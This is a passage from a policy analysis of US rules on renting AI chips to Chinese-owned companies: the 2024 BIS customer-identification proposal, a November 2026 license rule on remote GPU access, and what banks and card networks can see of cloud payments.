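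The proposed report would put payment details and the quantity of computing in one document. The duty to report would not depend on a cash payment. In one of BIS's examples, a US company invests in a foreign company and provides part of the investment as computing credits. The US company would have to report the deal if it had reason to believe the credits would pay for training a model covered by the proposal.

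Few customers would have been large enough. BIS left the technical conditions for later notices, but Executive Order 14110 had set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations, among other conditions. The 64 chips in the invented case, running at their full 16-bit speed for thirty days, would perform about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1/600 of the threshold. At $2.50 an hour per chip, reaching the threshold would cost about $70 million, and more in practice because chips seldom run at full speed during training.

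The proposal also gave the Secretary of Commerce two "special measures", modeled partly on Treasury sanctions procedures. The first let the Secretary ban or restrict accounts for customers in a foreign country where a significant number of people obtained or offered US cloud services for malicious cyber activity. The second let the Secretary act against a foreign person with a pattern of such conduct. A measure would lapse after 365 days unless the Secretary extended it.

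These powers were poorly suited to chip rentals. Training a commercial chatbot for a Chinese company is not a cyberattack, so it would not have justified a ban. The measures were also slow. The rule's text gave providers at least 180 days to comply, although BIS's introduction mentioned thirty. The Shenzhen company's rental would have ended long before the 180 days had passed.

### Costs and objections

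BIS estimated the total cost of compliance at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range is wide because BIS did not know how many companies the rule would affect. The low figure assumes 25 providers. The high figure adds all 1,812 US firms that the Census Bureau classifies as telecommunications resellers, although BIS thought most of them probably did not resell cloud services. BIS assumed that identifying and verifying a customer and recording the results would take an average of twenty minutes. It could not put a dollar value on the benefits.

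The Internet Infrastructure Coalition considered these figures far too low. One of its members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and $1 million or more to set up a program. The coalition also cited a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. Banks' costs are probably a poor guide to the cost of checking a small cloud account, but twenty minutes seems too little time to check a foreign company with several layers of owners.

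BIS received 522 comments, according to Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Many were about whether identity checks work. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security had concluded in September 2023 that such checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign attackers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition quoted the committee's warning that the market for stolen identities would grow to meet attackers' demand. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the checks costly and ineffective, and wanted the government to revise or rescind Executive Order 13984.

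This objection is strong for the cheap, disposable servers that hackers use but weaker for large GPU rentals. A stolen identity is of little use for negotiating a contract worth millions of dollars a year, and the renter still needs a source of funds. Large renters can instead use a lawful subsidiary, as ByteDance did, a route that the ownership checks addressed at least in part.

Commenters also warned that customers would leave for foreign clouds. Feldgoise and Dohmen took this seriously but supported the identification requirement as an important step. They advised BIS to delay the AI reporting requirement until allied countries had adopted complementary rules, because both well-intentioned and malicious developers might otherwise move. BIS had heard a similar warning about the special measures in 2021. It replied that the Secretary would have to weigh any competitive harm to US providers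 before imposing a measure, but this didn't address customers who might leave to avoid the paperwork.

On privacy, the Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) warned of harm to consumers and to free speech online. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition worried about people under repressive governments who rely on anonymous services, and about companies having to store sensitive data for years after a customer left. USCBC (2024), which represents American companies that do business with China, objected that the Stored Communications Act generally bars cloud companies from disclosing customer records without legal process. It also expected customers to refuse to share confidential details of their AI training.

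BIS had already made some concessions to privacy. It dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers, and it required providers to limit access to the files and protect them with encryption or other methods. It also argued that privacy laws either did not cover the data it wanted or exempted them. None of this addresses USCBC's point about the training reports, which would have gone to the government without a warrant or subpoena.

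Industry groups criticized the breadth of the IaaS definition. BIS wanted it to include content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their visitors, as well as proxy services and the systems that translate domain names into network addresses, arguing that attackers can use many kinds of service. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition feared that the definition would also cover blogging platforms and shared photo folders. SIIA, a software industry association, also found the definitions too broad. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and communications companies, argued that BIS had no authority to make providers collect data on transactions involving only US persons. The dispute hardly matters for rented GPUs, because any sensible definition of IaaS would include them.

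A provider could also apply for an exemption by running an approved program to deter abuse. BIS suggested that such programs could respond to suspicious activity by, among other things, accepting only trusted methods of payment. The Institute for Security and Technology (2024) saw potential in the exemption and asked for clearer standards. Exempt providers would still have had to report large training runs, but they would no longer have had to collect the seven payment items from their customers. Large cloud companies with established security teams were probably the best placed to qualify.

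### A scheme triggered by the amount of compute

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, published three months before the proposal, Egan and Heim (2023) suggested checking far fewer customers much more thoroughly. Their scheme would start at a threshold of total computing operations, initially about the number used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. They cited an estimate that training it had cost $50 million.

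Cloud companies would use billing data to estimate a customer's total operations. They charge for chips by the hour, so they can multiply chip-hours by the speed of the chip without looking at the customer's code or data. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access.

BIS treated payment details mainly as evidence of who the customer was, whereas Egan and Heim used the bill to measure how much computing the customer did. Egan and Heim's identity checks did not list card numbers or wallets, but did include directors, board members, beneficial owners, the purpose of the computing and, where relevant, anyone to whom the customer would sublet it. An unclear source of capital could count as a sign of high risk, and the provider might have to demand an explanation or cut the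 customer off. Strong ties to a country of concern were another sign of high risk, and this would have brought a company like ByteDance to the government's attention more directly than BIS's ownership fields.

The hypothetical 64-chip rental would fall far below the threshold, as would Shenzhen University's account. Egan and Heim accepted this because they were concerned with the most advanced models. They expected most customers to be far below or well above the threshold, and noted that orders of the relevant size usually go through a sales team anyway.

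They also recognized that customers might deliberately stay under a published threshold. Some bank customers had split up their transactions to avoid the $10,000 reporting rule, a practice called structuring that the United States made a crime. An AI developer could likewise divide a project into smaller ones or buy from several providers. Egan and Heim wanted each provider to look for single customers posing as several, and wanted providers to share information with each other. US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors, so Egan and Heim asked for official guidance. They also pointed to private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others.

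BIS's proposal had no mechanism for matching customers across providers, though it counted membership in a data-sharing consortium in favor of an exemption. Splitting an order still would not have avoided the proposal's basic identity checks, since these began with the first account. Egan and Heim suggested combining the approaches, with light checks for everyone under Executive Order 13984 and thorough checks above the compute threshold. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese access to cloud computing and recommended requiring a license for above-threshold sales to companies on the Entity List.

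### What became of the proposal

When comments closed on April 29, 2024, the law firm Akin expected BIS to issue a final rule. As of December 2026, BIS appears to have neither issued one nor formally withdrawn the proposal. The federal record, the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), lists the proposal under regulation number 0694-AJ35. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, describes it as proposed but not enacted. The entry is based on a March 2025 copy of the document, so it is weak evidence of the proposal's status in late 2026.

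President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the stated basis for the reports on AI training and for most of the duties concerning foreign resellers. The revocation did not cancel Executive Order 13984, which directs the department to regulate identity checks by US providers, including the payment items, and authorizes the special measures. Its mention of sub-lessees might also support some duties for resellers.

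BIS could therefore probably still finalize a reduced version, but until it issues a final rule, the proposal does not require any provider to collect the seven payment items. In November 2026 BIS took a different approach to offshore rentals and began requiring export licenses for large-scale remote access.

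## The 2026 license rule for remote access to chips

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license for supplying chips, not for renting them out. Under 15 C.F.R. § 744.24, a new section of the export regulations, a company needs a license to export, reexport (ship from one foreign country to another) or transfer restricted GPUs if it knows they will serve a data center providing large amounts of computing power to customers headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is an aggregate TPP of more than 12,000,000, roughly the score of 760 H100s.

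This design keeps part of BIS's 2009 position. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes the change as a material narrowing, not a complete reversal. Renting out a server is still not an export in itself, but it can now determine whether someone needed a license for the chips inside.

Because US export controls still apply to a chip once it is abroad, the rule can cover an Indonesian company such as Indosat or a British one such as Nscale, whereas the 2024 proposal on customer identification covered only US providers. The rule can also apply when the chips are built into a foreign-made server. Export rules often exempt foreign products with a small share of US content, but a reexporter cannot use that exemption when anyone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting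 GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

### Headquarters and knowledge

The rule covers a customer if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. The group has more than 20 members, including China (which includes Hong Kong), Cuba, Iran and North Korea. The data center can be anywhere. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) incorrectly describes the rule as covering data centers in the embargoed countries themselves.

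ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary Spring is therefore a covered customer, while the Shanghai office of a US company is not. Using an intermediary doesn't change the result, because BIS wrote the test to include "direct or indirect access" to computing power "to or for" a covered entity. If a Tokyo broker rents chips on behalf of a Chinese company, the result depends on where the Chinese company is headquartered. The word "entity" fits individuals less well. An engineer who rents in his own name for his employer is renting "for" a company, but a hobbyist in Shenzhen seems to fall outside the test.

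The supplier must also have "knowledge" of the use at the time of the transaction. Awareness of a high probability of that use is again enough, and investigators may infer this awareness from conscious disregard or willful avoidance of facts. In the Jakarta case, the server maker Aivres introduced INF Tech to Indosat before selling Indosat the servers, so in a similar sale today Aivres could hardly deny knowing who the user was. Nvidia sold to Aivres, and whether Nvidia had knowledge would depend on what Aivres told it and what warning signs it ignored.

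### Whose computing counts toward the threshold

Suppose a data center in Norway rents 300 H100s to each of three unrelated Chinese companies. Each company's chips have an aggregate TPP of about 4.7 million, well under the threshold, but together the three groups have about 14.2 million. Whether the operator's supplier needs a license depends on whether BIS counts each customer separately or adds their totals together.

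BIS's explanation of the rule supports both readings. Its description of § 744.24(a)(1) refers to a significant volume of computing power provided to or for "an entity", which suggests a separate count for each customer, but a few lines later it refers to significant volumes provided to "companies". Outside summaries differ in the same way. Wiley's lawyers use the singular, as does EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). Morrison Foerster refers to access for covered "customers" and advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves those customers from the computing that serves everyone else.

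The separate count fits the rule's purpose somewhat better. BIS wants to restrict computing power sufficient to train or run advanced models, and three unrelated companies with 300 chips each can't normally pool them to train one model. But the wording doesn't settle the question, and an operator that relies on the separate count risks a violation if BIS takes the other view. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and how chips are added up as key issues for industry to raise with BIS.

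The two readings require different evidence. If BIS counts each customer separately, an investigator needs to know which accounts belong to the same company. If it adds customers together, the investigator needs the operator's full list of Chinese-owned customers, and one customer's payments reveal little. Under either reading, the threshold does not apply to a company's total rentals worldwide. A company renting chips at several unconnected data centers could be under the threshold at each of them, and no single operator would know the total.

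Rental length is another difficulty, because 800 H100s exceed the threshold whether a customer has them for a year or an afternoon. None of the published explanations mentions a minimum rental period or specifies how to count customers who use the same chips one after another.

### Linked data centers and marketplaces

The threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that work together as one facility by pooling resources, spreading jobs among themselves and keeping copies of each other's data. A digital connection can be enough to link them. This rule keeps an operator from splitting one large cluster among several buildings and counting each separately. The provision fits a cloud company that moves its customers' jobs among three sites in Malaysia.

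The rule fits decentralized compute marketplaces less well. A marketplace might have 100 independent owners, each offering a server with eight H100s. One server has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 127,000, roughly 1% of the threshold. The rule applies if the owners' sites are linked data centers and one Chinese company rents all of them, because the total is then about 12.7 million. If the sites are not linked, each owner is far below the threshold.

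An ordinary marketplace probably falls outside the definition. The owners share a website and a payment system, but each machine usually runs its own customer's job, and the owners don't copy data to one another as parts of a unified whole. A network that spreads one training run over many owners' machines is harder to classify, because it shares resources and balances the work.

Even then, it is unclear whether BIS would treat a few servers in an office as a "data center", or who would need the license. The chips' owner may know nothing about the customer. The company behind the marketplace may know the customer, but it has never owned or shipped a chip and isn't obviously an exporter, reexporter or transferor, the groups that Section 744.24 covers.

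### Later changes and existing rentals

The rule can apply to a chip years after it lawfully reached a data center. If the data center starts providing computing above the threshold to covered customers, BIS requires the owner, the operator or another party "making the transfer" to get a license, whether or not that party took part in the original sale. This builds on BIS's 2025 definition of a transfer, under which a new use of a chip can count as a transfer even if the chip doesn't move.

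An operator therefore has to keep checking its customers. A Beijing company might buy a Malaysian customer mid-contract, or a Chinese customer might expand from 500 chips to 1,000. In the first case the operator's invoices wouldn't change, and only a new ownership check would reveal the sale.

Data centers that were already providing such services before publication have 90 days from the effective date, or until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue. Applying by then is not enough. BIS says that operators that continue without a license "face future export restrictions". This is a strange penalty for a license requirement, since it threatens the operator's future chip purchases without clearly making the continued service a violation. The threat may still be enough to make a company like Nscale comply, since it needs new chips to grow.

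BIS will review applications case by case, so operators cannot assume either approval or refusal.

Money sent before the rule in a large prepayment, like Tencent's to Oracle, may pay for computing used long after the deadline. The date of the bank transfer therefore doesn't show whether the service needed a license when Tencent used it. An investigator would need the contract and the usage logs.

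The license requirement has one large exemption, for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses products for an online shopper or videos for a social media user. BIS exempts them on the grounds that they don't pose the same national security threat. ByteDance and Tencent both run such systems. A payment for 5,000 chips used to recommend videos looks the same as one for 5,000 chips used to train a language model, and an operator could switch the chips from one job to the other without changing the bill.

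### Licenses for five more countries

A separate part of the rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others. A supplier needs the license even if it knows of no Chinese customer, for example when it sells to a Malaysian company buying chips for Malaysian hospitals.

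*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes that companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt on condition of monthly reports. According to Morrison Foerster, whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must file these reports. The exemption covers only the country licenses, so Oracle could receive chips in Malaysia without a country license and still need a license under § 744.24 to serve Tencent with them.

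The table applies both parts of the rule to rentals described earlier. It leaves out the recommender exemption because the customers' exact uses are mostly unknown.

| Rental | Covered customer | Above the threshold | Country license for new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent from Oracle, Southeast Asia | Yes | Yes | No, if Oracle receives them and the supplier reports |
| ByteDance through Spring, Norway | Yes, because of its parent | Yes | No |
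| INF Tech from Indosat, Indonesia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Datasection's unnamed customer, Osaka | Yes, if it is Tencent | Yes | No |
| Shenzhen University from Amazon | Yes | Almost certainly not | Depends on the location |
| Invented company, 64 H100s in Malaysia | Yes, because of its parent | Not by itself | Yes, unless the recipient is a US company |

The large deals far exceed the threshold of 12 million TPP. INF Tech's 2,304 chips would total about three times that even if they were no faster than H100s. The invented company rents about one million TPP, a twelfth of the threshold. Its rental remains lawful under § 744.24 unless BIS counts the data center's Chinese customers together and their total exceeds 12 million.

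### What a payment can now help prove

A Chinese company's payment to a foreign data center can now help show that a supplier or operator knew about a use that required a license.

An invoice is the clearest example. If Indosat bills INF Tech for 2,304 chips of a named model, the invoice identifies the customer and the hardware, and an investigator can calculate the TPP. It also proves that Indosat knew these facts, because Indosat wrote it. It proves much less about Aivres, which sold the servers earlier and may never have seen the invoice. A company must have known the facts at the time of the transaction in question, so the order of the documents matters.

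A payment that arrives before the chips is better evidence against everyone involved in buying them than a later payment. A data center that uses a Chinese customer's deposit to order servers can't plausibly claim it learned about the customer afterward. The same goes for a loan agreement like Nscale's. A lender that checked who owned Spring could have told Nscale about ByteDance, if Nscale didn't know already.

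The payer may also differ from the customer named in the contract. Suppose a Singapore company with an uninformative name signs a lease for 1,000 H100s, and the first payment comes from its parent company's bank account in Shenzhen. The operator's accounts department can now see that the customer has a Chinese parent, which the sales department needed to know. If the operator ignores this information, investigators could argue that it willfully avoided learning who its customer was.

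None of this makes the payment itself illegal. The rental may be below the threshold, a license may exist, or the chips may run a recommender system. A bank that sees "Tencent" and "$20 million" on a transfer can't tell which of these cases applies.

BIS has not built payment checks into the rule the way it tried to in 2024. According to its summary, data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the covered countries. This requirement is broader than the license test because it covers, for example, a 30% Chinese shareholder even if the customer's ultimate parent is elsewhere. The summary sets no minimum shareholding, lists no documents to collect, and does not mention cards, bank accounts or wallets.

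BIS's older advice to exporters does cover payment. Its list of warning signs includes a customer offering cash for a very expensive item that buyers would normally finance. A company that disregards such a sign will have trouble claiming ignorance. But BIS's summary does not require data centers to record where a customer's money came from, so the quality of the evidence will depend on each company's bookkeeping.

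### The other measures on remote access

The May 2026 guidance dealt with a narrower problem, the supply of chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad, and did not mention remote access. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had folded the license requirement for these companies into a new worldwide one. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule's new requirements, which raised doubts about the older requirement. BIS settled those doubts in the guidance. It also told bona fide data center operators that they did not have to stop using chips they already had, "until further notice". The November rule formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule and gives operators with large Chinese customers a deadline.

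BIS's January 2026 rule on the H200 covers the reverse case, in which the chips go to China and the concern is who else might log in remotely. The license conditions require the recipient's KYC checks to keep out, among others, organizations under other export restrictions. The rule also uses lists of remote users, which are more useful to an investigator than a general duty of due diligence because the investigator can compare the names with invoices and payers.

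The proposed Remote Access Security Act would extend BIS's authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to foreign persons' use of controlled technology over a network. The House passed it 369 to 22, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a post by the data center services company Introl, but it does not appear to have become law.

The difference matters for chips inside the United States. BIS's summary describes the November rule as a control on "overseas data centers". A chip that a US company buys and installs in Texas is not exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country, so renting it to a Chinese company over the internet seems to remain outside § 744.24. The bill would let BIS regulate that rental directly.

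### Arguments over the rule

The main argument for the rule is consistency, since Spring could rent chips in Norway that no supplier could sell it in Singapore without a license. BIS (2026) presented the rule as treating remote access more like physical shipments. The bureau fears that advanced models could help covered countries develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage and spread disinformation.

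A headquarters test is also easier to apply than BIS's May 2025 policy on weapons and military intelligence. A cloud provider can seldom tell what a model is for, but it can usually find out who owns a customer, at least when the customer is a subsidiary and not a broker. Because the test ignores a model's purpose, the rule covers a Chinese company training a medical chatbot as well as one working for the army, and licensing officers have to distinguish between them.

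Critics have objected to how the government made the rule. It took effect without prior notice and comment, although Johnson notes that the text runs to 132 pages. BIS's announcement credited the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which had also ordered it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, said in Stan's article. This outside drafting may be one reason BIS's explanation leaves open something as basic as the counting method.

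The choice of countries is also disputed. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS published no country-by-country evidence of diversion and did not show that new licenses would work better than enforcing the existing ones. It also notes that the rule appeared during an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of export violations, though BIS did not give this as a reason. The objection has some merit with regard to payments. Suppliers need no country license in Norway and Japan, where two of the best-documented rentals took place, so any restriction there depends on what they know about the customer.

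BIS threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions and a worse status under US export controls. According to EconoTimes, two Singapore ministries responded that they did not condone companies using ties to Singapore to get around other countries' export laws, and that they were consulting affected businesses.

The data center industry's most serious complaint may be about BIS's disputed account of earlier deployments, which Morrison Foerster warns creates a risk of enforcement. An operator that relied on the 2009 letter still has its old invoices, which could become evidence against it if BIS's view prevails. Companies have until January 19, 2027 to send BIS comments, about a month before the deadline for licensing existing services.

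## What banks and card companies can see of a cloud bill

In the invented case, the Singapore subsidiary's reseller, also in Singapore, bills it $130,000 for a month's use of 64 H100s. The reseller owes $115,200 to its cloud provider, a Delaware company. Each seller sends its customer an invoice that may list the chips and the hours, but the banks receive only an instruction to move a sum of money from one named account to another.

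### A wire transfer

The subsidiary's finance manager enters the reseller's name, bank and account number on her bank's website, along with the amount, the currency and perhaps a short note such as "INV 20714". Her bank adds the subsidiary's name, address and account number and turns all this into a payment message.

Because the bill is in US dollars, the message will probably pass through New York. Many foreign banks hold their dollars at a larger bank in the United States, called a correspondent bank, which sends and receives dollar payments for them. The correspondent sees the message but has no relationship with the subsidiary or the reseller, since its customer is the Singapore bank. If the subsidiary and the reseller both use that Singapore bank, the bank can change their balances on its own books, and no US bank sees the payment.

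The reseller pays the provider with a second wire transfer. The message for that transfer lists the reseller and the provider but not the subsidiary.

Two US rules from January 1995 set the minimum content of such messages. According to a summary in the Federal Register (2020), the Recordkeeping Rule requires a bank that sends a transfer of $3,000 or more to keep the sender's name and address, the amount, the date, any payment instructions from the sender and the identity of the recipient's bank. It must also keep the recipient's name, address and account number if it receives them. The Travel Rule, the subject of FinCEN's *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations* (1995), requires the bank to include this information in its message to the next bank. An intermediary correspondent bank must pass on what it received and keep a copy, but it does not have to seek missing information.

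These rules apply to US institutions. A Singapore bank follows Singapore's own rules. Like most countries' rules, they build on the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards.

Neither US rule requires anyone to state what the payment is for. The bank has to keep the finance manager's note if she writes one, but she can leave the line empty. ISO 20022, the message format that banks now use for most cross-border payments, has an optional code for the purpose of the payment and an "ultimate debtor" field for payments that one party makes on behalf of another. If the subsidiary named its Shenzhen parent there, the New York bank would see the name. But the subsidiary signed the contract and owes the money itself, so it has little reason to fill in the field. The free-text line holds 140 characters, enough for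 "64 H100, 720 hours", though the reseller needs only the invoice number to match the payment to the bill.

### A card payment

Large customers rarely pay for computing by card, partly because a 2% card fee on a $115,200 bill would cost the provider more than $2,000. Cards are more practical for smaller rentals. Suppose an engineer rents eight H100s for a day and owes $480.

A customer types his card number into the cloud provider's website. A payment processor, the company that runs the checkout page, receives the number, the expiry date and usually the billing address. It often collects his email and IP address too, which help it spot stolen cards. The processor sends a request through the provider's bank to the card network, such as Visa, which forwards it to the bank that issued the card. The request contains the card number, amount, time, merchant's name and location, and a four-digit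 category code. The issuing bank, which knows whose card it is, approves the charge.

Banks and card companies can learn little from the merchant's category code. A cloud company might have code 7372, which covers computer programming and data processing, but so might a firm that builds accounting software. The merchant's name is often more informative. A charge from a company that rents out only GPUs is almost certainly for GPU time, while a charge from Amazon Web Services could be for email, file storage or the rental of a hundred H100s.

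Card systems can carry the missing details. Some business cards support "Level 3" data, in which the merchant lists each item's description, quantity and unit price. If a provider sent "H100, 192 hours, $2.50", the issuing bank would know nearly everything it needs to calculate the computing power. Merchants mostly send such data to help corporate customers control expenses or to get lower card fees. No US rule requires it for cloud rentals, so the details are missing more because of business practice than because of technology.

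The Travel Rule doesn't cover the card charge, whatever its size. FinCEN's definition of a funds transfer excludes payments through point-of-sale systems and automated clearinghouses, the batch networks that many US companies use to pay regular bills. It also excludes transfers covered by a US consumer-protection law, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. Congress later extended that law to most electronic transfers that consumers send abroad, so the agencies had to adjust their definitions to keep those transfers within the 1995 rules (*Definitions of Transmittal of Funds and Funds Transfer*, Federal Register, 2013). Card companies still keep detailed records because they need them to bill cardholders and settle disputes.

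None of the firms in the table normally learns the chip type, the hours or the name of a user behind a reseller.

| Firm | What it normally receives | What it knows about the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Payer's bank | Recipient's name and account, amount, note | Its customer's business and declared owners |
| Correspondent bank | Names, addresses and accounts in the message, amount, note | Only what the message contains |
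| Recipient's bank | Sender's name, amount, note | Its own customer's business, but not that customer's clients |
| Card issuer | Merchant's name, category code, amount, time | The cardholder, who may be a broker or an employee |
| Card network | Card number, merchant, category code, amount | Usually not the cardholder's name |
| Payment processor | Card number, billing address, often email and IP address | Who paid and from where they connected |

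### What a bank checks

When a company opens an account, the Customer Due Diligence Rule of 2016 requires a US bank to find out who owns the company, verify those people's identities and form an idea of what the company does. Like the 2024 cloud proposal, the rule covers individuals who own at least 25% of the company or control it, so the bank's form may not show where the parent company is headquartered. In practice, a bank often asks for a chart of the corporate group to find these individuals, and the chart would show a Chinese parent.

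FinCEN proposed on November 17, 2026 to make permanent an existing exception that lets banks skip collecting ownership information again each time a company opens another account, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). The law firm sees little value in collecting the same facts repeatedly. That is reasonable unless the ownership has changed, as when a Beijing group buys a Singapore software company after it opens its first account. Banks also lack a possible cross-check on brokers organized in the United States, because in March 2025 FinCEN stopped requiring US companies to report their owners to it. It made that change permanent with a final rule in August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

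When a payment arrives, sanctions screening software compares the names in the message with the Treasury Department's lists, allowing for different spellings, and holds the payment if it finds a likely match. "Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd." would match nothing unless Treasury had listed it, though a bank also has to consider companies that sanctioned parties own. Many banks load BIS's Entity List into the same software. A payment from iFlytek might then produce an alert, but the Entity List restricts exports and does not by itself freeze anyone's money.

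In transaction monitoring, a bank sets rules that flag unusual behavior over days or months, such as a sudden jump in volume, a new destination country, or money that enters an account and leaves the same afternoon. An analyst then reviews the flagged payments. Cloud bills tend not to trigger these rules because they are regular, and a software company that sends $130,000 to a cloud reseller every month is doing what it told the bank it would do. A broker's account looks odder because money from one client goes straight out to a provider, but the same is true of every honest reseller's account.

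The analyst can ask the customer for the invoice or contract. A correspondent bank has to send the request through the Singapore bank. For an ordinary transfer, asking for these documents is probably the bank's best chance of learning that the money paid for H100s.

If the activity still looks wrong, the bank files a SAR. It must file one when a transaction, or a group of related transactions, totals at least $5,000 and the bank knows or has reason to suspect that the money comes from a crime, that someone is trying to avoid the reporting rules, or that the activity has no apparent lawful purpose. For money services businesses, which include money transmitters and many cryptocurrency exchanges, the threshold is $2,000.

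FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) lists banks, casinos, money services businesses and insurance companies among the institutions that must run anti-money-laundering programs. Cloud companies have no such duty. Card networks must run these programs, but theirs mainly cover which banks they allow to issue cards and sign up merchants. FinCEN's rules generally exempt a payment processor that only collects bills for a seller under an agreement with that seller. The processor that saw the engineer connect from Shenzhen may therefore have no duty to file a SAR.

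Regulators also want banks to direct resources toward higher-risk customers and activities. The Federal Reserve proposed this in July 2026 and said that its own enforcement would focus on "significant or systemic" failures, Morrison Foerster reports. Other agencies had made similar proposals in April. A bank that follows this approach has even less reason to have an analyst review a routine cloud bill unless someone tells it that such bills are a risk.

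### The $10,000 cash report and structuring

The best-known US reporting threshold, $10,000, applies only to cash, so it has almost nothing to do with rented GPUs. A bank files a currency transaction report when a customer deposits, withdraws or exchanges more than $10,000 in coins and banknotes in a day. The report creates a record of transactions that would otherwise leave little trace. Tencent's prepayment of roughly $2.1 billion to Oracle would not trigger one if it went by wire. FinCEN has lowered the cash threshold in some places. In listed areas near the southwest border, money services businesses must report cash transactions starting at $1,000, according to PolicyRisk.

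A cloud company that accepted more than $10,000 in physical cash would have to file a similar report, as any US business would. Congress extended that duty to cryptocurrency in 2021, which could have made GPU providers report the larger crypto payments they receive. But in January 2024, the Internal Revenue Service told businesses not to count cryptocurrency until it issued regulations.

Structuring means arranging transactions to stop a US financial institution from filing a required report or keeping a required record. The usual example is a person with $15,000 in cash who makes two deposits of $7,500. FinCEN's regulation defines the term only for cash, but the criminal statute, 31 U.S.C. § 5324, also covers the records that banks must keep of transfers of $3,000 or more. It is a crime to pay a provider's $9,000 bill with four wires of $2,250 so that the bank won't have to record them,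 even if the money and the rental are both legitimate.

Whether a series of small payments counts as structuring depends on its purpose. Renting 48 H100s at $2.50 an hour each costs $2,880 a day. If the provider charges daily, the customer makes thirty payments in a month, each below $3,000, for a total of $86,400. That isn't structuring, because the billing cycle and the number of chips determined the amounts. The same is true of an account that automatically buys another $500 of credit whenever the balance runs low.

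A bank that sees only the amounts can't tell the two apart. To prosecute, the government would need evidence of the payer's intent, such as an email asking the provider to split an invoice because of the bank's limit. The bank needs only suspicion to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). But a monitoring rule that flagged every series of similar payments under $3,000 would also flag a large share of software subscriptions.

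Splitting a rental to stay below the export rule's threshold of 12 million TPP may break export law, but it isn't structuring, because the threshold determines who needs a license, not which records a bank keeps.

### FinCEN and BIS's joint alerts

FinCEN and BIS issued joint alerts in June 2022 and May 2023 to help banks spot Russian attempts to get US goods despite export controls. The first listed nearly two dozen "red flags", and the second singled out nine tariff codes for high-priority goods, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Evasion Is Target of New Tool*.

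The third, on November 6, 2023, covered the rest of the world, including China. Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN and BIS Issue Joint Notice* counts 13 red flags in it. The two agencies also gave banks a key term, "FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT", to put in their SARs. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* says the term goes in a field for notes to FinCEN. It adds that banks should keep using "FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS" for Russia, or use both terms if they are unsure which applies.

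A key term is a label that lets investigators find the relevant reports. Matthew Axelrod, then BIS's top enforcement official, said the new key term would lead to more investigations and more additions to the Entity List, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New Joint Alert With FinCEN Will Result in More Export Enforcement Leads* (2023).

He had some basis for this. According to Paul, Weiss, FinCEN reported in September 2023 that banks and other institutions had filed SARs covering nearly $1 billion after the first two alerts, and that the reports had given BIS agents leads and supported new Entity List entries. That figure covers suspected violations, not proven ones. In discussing a different SAR total, FinCEN has since warned that such filings can include attempted payments and lawful activity. FinCEN doesn't appear to have published a comparable total for the global key term, and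 no public figure shows how many SARs concern chips, let alone rented ones.

None of the red flags appears to concern rented computing, which is unsurprising because a Chinese company could lawfully rent an H100 in Singapore in November 2023. The alerts are also about trade in goods. A tariff code helps a bank financing a shipment of servers, but a month of GPU time has no tariff code and never passes through customs. Money Laundering News' *FinCEN and BIS Issue Joint Notice on SAR Filings* (2023) concluded that, in practice, banks should look harder at many customers in international trade. Those customers might not include the invented subsidiary, since it ships nothing.

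General warning signs, such as a company with no visible business, apply to companies that rent GPUs as well as those that buy them. A bank could also use the global key term for a suspected violation of the November 2026 rule, because the term covers evasion of export controls unrelated to Russia. But banks lack a description of how a suspicious GPU rental would look in their own data.

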